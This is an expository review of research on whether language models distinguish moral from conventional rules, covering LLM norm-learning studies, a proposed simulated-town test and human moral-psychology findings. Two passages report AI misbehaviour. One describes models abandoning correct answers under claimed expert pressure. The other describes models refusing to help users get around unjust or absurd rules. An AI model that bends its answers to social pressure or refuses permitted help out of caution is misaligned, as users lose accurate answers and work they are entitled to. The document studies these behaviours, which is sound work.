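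In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar complain that existing evaluations of language models focus on whether the models' moral verdicts match human judgments. A model can agree with people that hitting someone and wearing pajamas to school are both wrong without recognizing that they are wrong for different reasons.

*Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) used ten misdeeds that earlier research had classified as moral or conventional. GPT-4 and university students each explained why the acts were or weren't wrong. Nearly 300 American adults, who didn't know that a computer had written half of the explanations, rated GPT-4's as better on almost every measure. However, the researchers never asked GPT-4 whether an authority's permission would change its verdict.

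Two other studies compare moral categories with each other. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had many models judge the severity of moral violations and found that the more capable models' judgments differed more from people's. But the four-year-olds' ratings of hitting and pajamas showed that severity is separate from authority-dependence. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three small models and found that the models represented six moral categories, such as harm and fairness, in distinct but related ways. The training data contrasted each category with neutral sentences, not with breaches of convention, so the result doesn't show whether these models represent the difference between a moral rule and a convention.

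*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) uses Kohlberg's stages, in which "conventional" describes a person's reasoning rather than a rule. Reasoning that appeals to law, duty and social order, for example, is conventional in this sense, even when it concerns a moral rule such as the one against murder. A model's score on Kohlberg's scale therefore doesn't show which rules the model classifies as ones an authority could change.

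Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether nine models, most of them a year or more old, would change an answer when told that experts or most people favored the other one. On moral questions, strong pressure overturned 37.1% of answers that matched the benchmark and corrected 36.8% of those that didn't. On factual questions, it overturned 31.8% of right answers and corrected 40.2% of wrong ones. The models seemed unable to tell good moral advice from bad. But they had initially matched the benchmark on only 50.3% of the moral questions, about the rate expected by chance, so they had little basis for judging the advice.

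The experts in that study were endorsing an answer, whereas a teacher who allows hitting is trying to change the rule. A model might change its answer to match the experts' because it assumes they know more, and still deny that a teacher could make hitting acceptable.

*Blind Refusal* (2026) comes closer to the authority question. It reports that language models refuse to help users get around rules that are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. Its cases include rules that people never agreed to or had no representation in making. A refusal in these cases doesn't show that the model treats every rule as binding regardless of who made it, because refusing to help someone break a rule is different from judging that breaking it is wrong. The model might have learned to refuse out of caution.

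### New rules in a simulated café

Two studies from late 2026 used invented rules, so they show how models learn when their reading is no help.

Li and colleagues wrote 50 norms of four types for NormGym, the simulation with hidden norms described earlier. Some limit where people may go, such as which door they may leave by. Others prescribe a procedure, such as never moving two turns in a row. A third type sets the shape of the line at the counter, such as a zigzag. The fourth divides up shared things, for instance by reserving certain seats for people in orange shirts.

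The model spends 200 turns among five to nine other characters, at least one of whom breaks the norm. It writes down its best guess at the norm as it goes. The researchers then freeze the guess and run 300 test episodes in which the shortest route always breaks the norm. To succeed, the model must complete both parts of its task, such as ordering and then leaving, without ever breaking the norm.

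| Who was tested | Success on the same floor plan | Success on a new floor plan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Four smaller models | 0–3.3% | 0–4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its score when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was finding the norm, not obeying it. The human score shows that people can do the task, but the comparison favors people because Li and colleagues tested them on 25 of the norms and kept only the best performance on each.

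The models learned mainly from their own punishments. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that characters must not move within six squares of someone from another group. It then saw others make 173 such moves without punishment, but kept the guess until the characters punished one of its own moves. Every real violation in NormGym gets an immediate red mark, so one unmarked move should have been enough to reject the guess. Li and colleagues also trained a small model on some norms and tested it on others of the same type. Its score rose from zero to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from other characters' behavior.

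Learning from one's own punishments is merely inefficient when the rule is about doors, but a self-driving car that learned not to hit pedestrians this way would have to hit some of them first.

### Copying the rule and everything else

In *Reading the Room*, Andrea Wynn and colleagues used written debate instead of movement. A small language model, Gemma-3 4B, joined two GPT-5-nano models discussing difficult exam questions. The group had a hidden norm about how to write, such as including a certain symbol or replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal." When the newcomer's message followed the norm, the others shared their reasoning, which helped it answer correctly. Otherwise, they wrote only "No response."

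Newcomers that had only a record of the last ten debates mostly failed to follow the norm, even when the far stronger Claude Sonnet wrote the messages. Results were much better when another model compared the newcomer's draft with the group's messages and edited it to fit, but they depended heavily on the editor. Drafts edited by Gemma 4 31B followed the norm about 69% of the time, compared with about 36% for Qwen3 8B and 35% for GPT-5 Nano.

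Next, Wynn and colleagues gave the established members personal habits that nobody enforced. In one debate, the norm required a particular symbol, and the members also habitually used a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish." The editing model inferred that every message must contain all four. In general, the better an editor followed the real norm, the more of the habits it copied. Editors that also looked at which messages the group had rejected copied somewhat fewer habits.

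A newcomer who copies every part of a message won't discover that some parts are unnecessary. A message with the symbol, the triangle and both words gets a reply, so all four seem necessary. To find out which one mattered, the newcomer would have to leave something out and see whether the others still replied.

The researchers then limited messages to 200 words and gave the members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or setting out twelve numbered steps, so that copying them would use up much of the limit. They told the newcomer and its editor about the limit. Preschoolers in a similar position copy fewer pointless actions, but the models' accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply, each by more than half for Gemma 4 31B. Wynn and colleagues take this as evidence that the models kept copying. That explanation is reasonable, since the editors that had copied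 most also had the largest drops, but it is an inference from the drop in performance.

GPT-5.6 Sol did better in NormGym, where it never mistook an unpunished habit for the norm. The two results don't necessarily conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol is a much stronger model than the editors that Wynn and colleagues tested with habits. NormGym also marks each offender at the moment of the violation, while a newcomer in the debate learns only that something in a long message was unacceptable. And Li and colleagues checked only eight norms that the model had already mastered, though the extra habit still lowered its success on two of them.

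### A test of whether a rule is moral or conventional

Both studies test whether a model can find and follow a rule, but neither NormGym nor the debates in *Reading the Room* test whether it can infer that the rule is moral or conventional. The norm in NormGym stays the same after the model has learned it, so a model that took "leave by the left door" for a universal moral law would score exactly as well as one that took it for a café's house rule.

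A better test could start with a simulated town that has 24 invented rules about unfamiliar acts, so that the model can't rely on its reading. The engineers would program how the inhabitants react to violations, both before and after the town council drops a rule, and at home and away. This would give each rule a known status. Authority-dependence and generalizability can vary separately, so there should be six rules of each of these kinds:

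| If the council drops the rule, do people still object to violations? | Do people object to the same act in other towns? |
|---|---|
| Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No |
| No | Yes |
| No | No |

At first, the model would see only the town under its present council, where people obey all 24 rules equally and punish violations of them equally. It would then estimate the probability of a "yes" to each question for each rule. The right estimate at this stage is 50%, because the answer to each question is "yes" for half the rules and nothing the model has seen distinguishes them from the other half. If the model classified the rules correctly, the engineers would know that they had left a clue somewhere, perhaps in the names of the acts.

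The engineers could then add one kind of evidence at a time: the injuries violations cause, a visit to a second town, an inhabitant who answers questions correctly 90% of the time, or a guidebook. After each addition, the model would answer both questions again. A model that guessed at random would get at least 18 of the 24 authority questions right about 1% of the time.

A model must not be able to find the right answers just by tracking harm. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes this problem in its test of whether models act on their own moral judgments. In the main cases, following the rule was almost always also the less harmful choice, so a model that avoided harm looked the same as one that respected rules. The researchers added a second set of cases in which following the rule hurts someone, but the two sets also differed in length and in who wrote them. They note that a fair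 comparison would match each case in the second set with a version in which the rule protects people. The simulated town needs similar pairs. It also needs a rule like keeping right, where violations cause injuries only as long as everyone else obeys. Otherwise, a model could succeed by calling every harmful act a moral wrong.

The last part of the test would be to see what the model does. In one case, the council repeals some of the rules, everyone in town hears about it, and the model goes on with its errands. In a separate case, the model moves to the second town while the first council's rules stay as they were. A model might answer every question correctly and still keep to the old side of the path after the repeal, or stop protecting people as soon as the council allows it to.

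## Whether people draw a sharp line between moral and conventional rules

The engineers gave every rule in the simulated town a definite status, but rules in real communities may not have one. Anyone who asks whether a rule is moral or conventional assumes that people treat it as one or the other, and that those who think it holds regardless of what the authorities say also think it holds everywhere. Turiel's schoolyard studies mostly support both assumptions, but the support is weaker when researchers ask about other acts or question other people.

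### Harmless acts that people condemn

Shweder had reported that people in Bhubaneswar treated seemingly harmless acts as moral wrongs, and Turiel had replied that these people believed the acts would make someone suffer. To address this reply, Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, made up stories in which it seemed that nobody was hurt and asked participants whether anyone had been. In one story, a family eats its dog after a car kills it. In another, a man has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks and eats it. The 360 participants were adults and children of high and low social status in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities.

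Students at elite universities mostly treated these acts as matters of convention or personal preference. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, treated them as moral wrongs, and their emotional reactions predicted their judgments better than the harm they perceived. Haidt reports that social class made a much bigger difference than country. A researcher who had tested only elite students would have found roughly the distinction Turiel drew between moral and conventional rules.

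The questions differed from Turiel's, though. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Haidt and colleagues asked whether someone should stop or punish the person. They also asked whether both customs were OK if people in one country often did this and people in another never did. They did not ask whether an authority could permit the act, and their question about punishment had the same weakness as Shweder's. *The Quest for the Boundaries of Morality* (Stich, 2019) nevertheless describes the answers as authority-independent. Royzman, Landy and Goodwin suggested that the poorer participants were simply worse at imagining a world with different rules, but they did not test this on richer and poorer groups.

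Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues corrected the design. They used similar stories, including one about defecating in a Buddhist temple, and asked whether anyone was harmed before asking questions close to Turiel's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that participants often called an act harmless and still judged it wrong in the way Turiel considers moral. One of these studies, *Are there different moral domains?* (Berniūnas, Dranseika and Sousa), was conducted in Mongolia. Another, *Beyond the Moral Domain* (Berniūnas, Silius and Dranseika, 2019), started from the hypothesis that Chinese participants would not separate moral norms (*daode*) from norms of cultured behavior (*wenming*). *Moralization East and West* compared three countries and found Chinese participants slightly more inclined than Americans and Lithuanians to moralize the usual range of acts.

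Turiel's own data contain a similar case. In the 1991 study that covered abortion and pornography, a substantial number of American students said that incest was wrong even in other countries and regardless of the law. They seldom mentioned harm, and instead appealed to custom or to what was psychologically, biologically or religiously normal. Turiel and his co-authors did not call these judgments moral, reserving that word for clear cases of harm, unfairness or violated rights. That is a legitimate use of the word, but an observer who wants to know what people would say if the law changed should rely on the students' answers.

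### Whipping, spanking and commando training

Haidt's stories challenge the idea that only harmful acts get the moral pattern of answers. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) tested whether harmful acts always get it. They noticed that earlier researchers had asked about almost nothing worse than pulling hair or pushing a child off a swing, even when the respondents were imprisoned murderers.

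Their online survey had 1,635 adult participants. Each read one story, said whether the act was OK, read a changed version and answered again. In six pairs of stories, the two versions differed in whether the authorities had prohibited the act. In one pair, a third-grade teacher spanks a disruptive boy either against the law and her principal's orders, or with the principal's permission where no law forbids it. In another, a sergeant physically abuses elite commandos during mock interrogations.

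The last column of this table gives the share of people who objected under the ban and would still object without it, assuming that nobody would object only if there were no ban.

| Act | OK when prohibited | OK when not prohibited | Objectors who would still object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusing military trainees | 9% | 58% | 46% |
| Hitting | 14% | 52% | 56% |
| Spanking a pupil | 5% | 44% | 59% |
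| Whipping a sailor | 6% | 22% | 83% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 1% | 15% | 86% |
| Pulling hair | 4% | 14% | 90% |

The last column would be 100% throughout if everyone treated rules against harm as independent of authority, and near zero if everyone treated them as conventions. The figures for spanking, hitting and military training are close to the middle.

Paulo Sousa and Jared Piazza objected that many participants probably thought the harm was justified. This is a good objection to the military story, in which participants read that most people in the military believed the mock interrogations prepared trainees for what they might face. A participant who agreed could think the sergeant's only fault was disobeying orders, so he would have done nothing wrong without those orders. The objection is weaker for prisoner abuse, but the large majority gave Turiel's answer there anyway.

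Two other pairs moved the act to a different time or place. Many participants said it was OK for an officer to give a drunken sailor five lashes 300 years ago but not in 2004. But in the older story, no law forbade whipping and almost everyone approved of it, so the date, the law and public opinion all changed together. In the other pair, 11% accepted slavery in ancient Greece and Rome and 7% accepted it in the American South. Kelly and colleagues call this difference dramatic, but it is only four percentage points, and about nine in ten people condemned slavery in both places.

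The last pair was about eating parts of dead relatives at a funeral, which the researchers chose because it is disgusting but harms nobody. Of the participants, 74% accepted the practice in foreign cultures and 56% accepted it among a group in Northern California. On Nichols's theory, disgust should have made people apply the rule everywhere, but some who objected to the practice in Northern California accepted it in foreign cultures.

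### The same wrongs in seven societies

To meet Sousa's objection, a study needed acts that nobody would defend. In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett, Kanovsky and ten co-authors (2015) used seven such acts, including rape, theft, perjury and a man beating his wife without provocation. They interviewed people in California, a Ukrainian town and five small-scale societies, among them the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Shuar of Ecuador. Participants rated each act on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good." They rated it again after hearing that an important local person had approved of it, that it had happened long ago, or that it had happened far away.

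The researchers expected people to condemn distant wrongdoing less, arguing that people condemn wrongdoing partly to protect their own reputations, which helps them mainly among neighbors. Stich, one of the co-authors, reports that people in all seven societies rated the acts as less bad when they were long ago or far away. An authority's approval had a clear effect in four of the seven.

Piazza and Sousa (2016), in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, reanalyzed the answers by counting how many people who had first called an act bad or extremely bad later stopped calling it bad at all. On average, about 90% still called it bad to some degree. Across all societies and changes, the figure ranged from 77%, among the Tsimane when the act was moved to the distant past, to 98%. Some of those who changed their minds may have assumed that the authority knew of a good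 reason for the act.

Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016) replied in *Moral parochialism misunderstood* that they had never predicted reversals, only milder condemnation. They found that people whose judgments became milder outnumbered those whose judgments became harsher by more than four to one after an authority's approval, nine to one for the distant past and eleven to one for distant places. Piazza and Sousa had counted only judgments that stayed on the "bad" side of the scale, and found 16% milder and 10% harsher. Adding the reversals, which could only make judgments milder, raises their ratio from 1.6 to somewhat under 3, which is still lower than Fessler and colleagues' ratios. When Fessler and colleagues reduced the scale to "bad" and "not bad," as their critics wanted, the effect remained in six of the seven societies.

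Both sides can be right, because one measures whether people judge an act wrong and the other measures how wrong they judge it. People who rate a rape "bad" instead of "extremely bad" still consider it wrong, so their judgments can soften even though most people in all seven societies treated these acts as wrong regardless of authority, place or time. But an observer who wants to predict how angry people will be, or whether they will intervene, also needs to know that people judge distant acts less harshly.

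### When the properties separate

Piazza and Sousa defend a narrower version of Turiel's claim, which is that people treat a harmful act as wrong everywhere and under any authority when they see it as unjust. The seven-society data fit this well. But it covers only one group of rules, and elsewhere the properties often separate:

| Who judged which act | Wrong even if authorities allow it? | Wrong in other places or for other people? | Obviously harmful? |
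|---|---|---|---|
| Orthodox Jewish children, breaking certain religious rules | Yes | No | No |
| American college students, spitting in one's own water at dinner | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Children in Arab villages in Israel, calling a teacher by his first name | Yes | Yes | No |
| Many American adults, abusing military trainees | No | Not asked | Yes |

The first row is from Nucci and Turiel's 1993 study. The children's answers make sense if the children thought God had made these rules for Jews. No rabbi could then repeal them, but a Christian classmate would do nothing wrong by ignoring them. A learner that had only the labels "moral" and "conventional" would get these rules wrong either way. It would wrongly conclude that the classmate had to follow them if it labeled them moral, or that the rabbi could change them if it labeled them conventional.

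The third row is from a 1987 study by Mordecai Nisan, which Stich describes. It concerns one of Turiel's standard breaches of convention.

The way researchers choose their examples may also make the line look sharper than it is. Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker matched moral and conventional misdeeds for how serious children thought they were. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the children then failed to distinguish the two kinds, whether they were asked about changing the rule, obligation or reasons. This 2002 conference paper can't outweigh dozens of published studies, but it raises a fair worry that other studies may find a sharp line because they compare serious moral misdeeds with minor conventional ones.

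### Is moral judgment a natural kind?

None of this proves the moral/conventional distinction useless. A category can have typical features that some of its members lack. Most cats have tails, for example, but a Manx cat without one is still a cat. The philosopher Victor Kumar defends the distinction in much the same way.

The argument starts from Hilary Putnam's account of words such as "gold." People could pick out typical pieces of gold long before anyone knew what gold was. Chemists later found what most of those pieces had in common, and that discovery settled doubtful cases, such as fool's gold. Psychologists could treat "moral judgment" the same way. They would look for properties that tend to occur together in typical cases and not elsewhere, and use those properties to define moral judgment.

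According to Kumar, a person who judges an act morally wrong takes the wrong to be serious, general, independent of authority, and objective, meaning that if two people disagree about it, at least one is mistaken. He drops Turiel's requirement that the person explain the wrong by harm, so Haidt's participants are not counterexamples to his account. He also says the pattern "is not supposed to be exceptionless," so it isn't refuted by one group of children who attribute one of these four features to an act without another.

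Stich objects that people seem to be objectivists about some moral questions and not others. He adds that, when he wrote, nobody had asked the same participants about all four features, so there was no direct evidence that the features cluster. Seriousness also does not separate moral violations from conventional ones. Turiel's participants thought it worse for a boy to wear a dress to school than to steal an eraser, and Stich is willing to bet that most people would also think it worse to turn up naked to a grandmother's funeral than to steal an eraser.

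Stich also doubts that it is clear what it means for the features to "usually" go together, since nobody can list and count all possible misdeeds. I think Kumar's claim doesn't require such a count. A watcher in Ohio will meet a limited number of rules, and "usually" can refer to those. Suppose that, of the rules people there treat as authority-independent, they also treat 90% as general, compared with 10% of the rest. If they treat half of all rules as general, learning that they treat a rule as authority-independent raises the chance that they treat it as general from 50% to 90%. The watcher could use this correlation whether or not it reflects a natural kind. But to find it, researchers would have to sample the rules people actually live by, and so far they have mostly picked clear examples of each type.

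### How a norm becomes moral

Leibo and colleagues explain these mixed cases by starting from the community instead of the act. They call a behavior a convention if people repeat it because of precedent, and a norm if a conventional pattern of approval and disapproval among strangers encourages it. Driving on the correct side of the road is both. In their account, someone who calls a norm moral is claiming that it has both priority and wide scope. This claim also expresses approval, which makes listeners more likely to follow the norm.

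People can claim that almost any norm is unconditional. Leibo and colleagues think that most norms are largely arbitrary, and that the ones people have absorbed most deeply feel unconditional to them. A new law against discriminatory speech, for example, may at first affect only what people say in public. After years of compliance, they may follow it in private too, without thinking of the law. By then they may be unable to say why a forbidden remark is wrong, just as Haidt's participants struggled to explain what was wrong with cleaning a toilet with the flag.

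Turiel would expect a child to condemn a harmful act that nobody had ever forbidden, but to let the authorities decide whether a harmless act is allowed, however old the rule against it. Leibo and colleagues' account suggests instead that long practice matters more than harm. Smetana's experiment with nonsense words supports Turiel, because preschoolers condemned unfamiliar acts that made a child cry, though a defender of Leibo and colleagues' account could reply that the children had already absorbed a general norm against making people cry. The answers about dogs and flags support Leibo and colleagues.

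Keeping right is a difficult case for Leibo and colleagues. Few norms are more practiced or more automatic, and other drivers punish lapses at once by honking. Yet an Ohio driver who drifts to the right on a British road knows immediately that the mistake is hers. She still has the habit, but she never judged that the rule applied in Britain. So absorbing a rule deeply can't be enough to make it seem unconditional. Leibo and colleagues also leave room for Turiel's view, since they take no position on whether every lasting society needs norms that limit harm.

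If a rule can gain moral status as people practice it, an estimate of that status can go out of date. If people interviewed in 1990 regarded a rule as a mere regulation, a program based on those interviews might be wrong about how the same people regard it today.

### A profile in place of a label

A learner can drop the two labels and estimate how each rule responds to each kind of change. For a rule and a change *c*, let

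*q*(*c*) = P(a person judges the act wrong after *c* | that person judges it wrong now)

A rule that fitted Turiel's moral pattern would have *q* near 1 for changes of place, time and authority, and one that fitted the conventional pattern would have *q* near 0 for all three. This table gives profiles for four rules. Each row changes one thing and keeps everything else the same. The 46% comes from Kelly and colleagues' survey, and the other values are guesses. In the religious column, the guesses about other communities and about the authorities follow the direction of Nucci and Turiel's results.

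| Change | Keep right | Don't hit pedestrians | A religious rule, for an Orthodox Jewish child | Don't abuse military trainees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in another community do it | 98% | 99% | 15% | 80% |
| It happens at another time | 98% | 99% | 90% | 65% |
| The authorities allow it | 90% | 98% | 90% | 46% |
| Everyone else does it | 20% | 98% | 85% | 70% |
| It no longer hurts anyone | 60% | 10% | 95% | 20% |

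The driving rule depends most on which side everyone else drives on, as Lewis's definition would suggest. That can explain the first column, which may look odd for a convention. If only the place changes, the driver could be in Indiana, where traffic also keeps right. If only the law changes, the oncoming cars are still on the other side. The religious rule shows almost the opposite pattern. It hardly depends on what others do or whether anyone gets hurt, but it depends heavily on who is acting.

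A learner can't always find the combined effect of two changes by multiplying their separate effects. For keeping right, multiplying the figures for the law and for everyone else's behavior gives 0.90 × 0.20, or 18%. But if Ohio changed the law and everyone switched, as in Sweden, hardly anyone would still think it wrong to keep left. The learner needs a separate estimate for when both change together, as they do for someone who travels from Ohio to Britain.

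The identifiability problem is therefore larger for profiles than for labels. Each of the five changes can happen or not, which makes 32 possible situations. Recordings in which none of them happens cover only one of these. One interview question could tell two labels apart, but filling in a column of the table takes five, and finding out which changes interact takes more. If Kumar is right that the features cluster, the learner can skip some questions by guessing some entries from others.

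One advantage of the profile is that some of its entries vary within Ohio. Drivers sometimes use empty roads, where keeping left would hurt nobody. Leibo and colleagues describe a road with a posted limit of 65 miles per hour where everyone expects drivers to go 75. Driving on such roads shows how much people follow each other rather than the sign. But a driver who keeps right on an empty road may only be following a habit, and nothing in Ohio shows what drivers would do if everyone else kept left.

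Interviews can fill in the remaining entries, but the people interviewed may disagree. When the law and the principal allowed spanking, 56% of Kelly and colleagues' participants still objected and 44% did not. With about 180 people answering, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, and 10,000 answers would reduce it to about one point. The learner would then know almost exactly how divided people are, but it couldn't tell what the next parent thinks. If it labeled the rule against spanking moral and expected every parent to object, it would be wrong about 44% of them, and if it labeled the rule a convention, it would be wrong about the rest.
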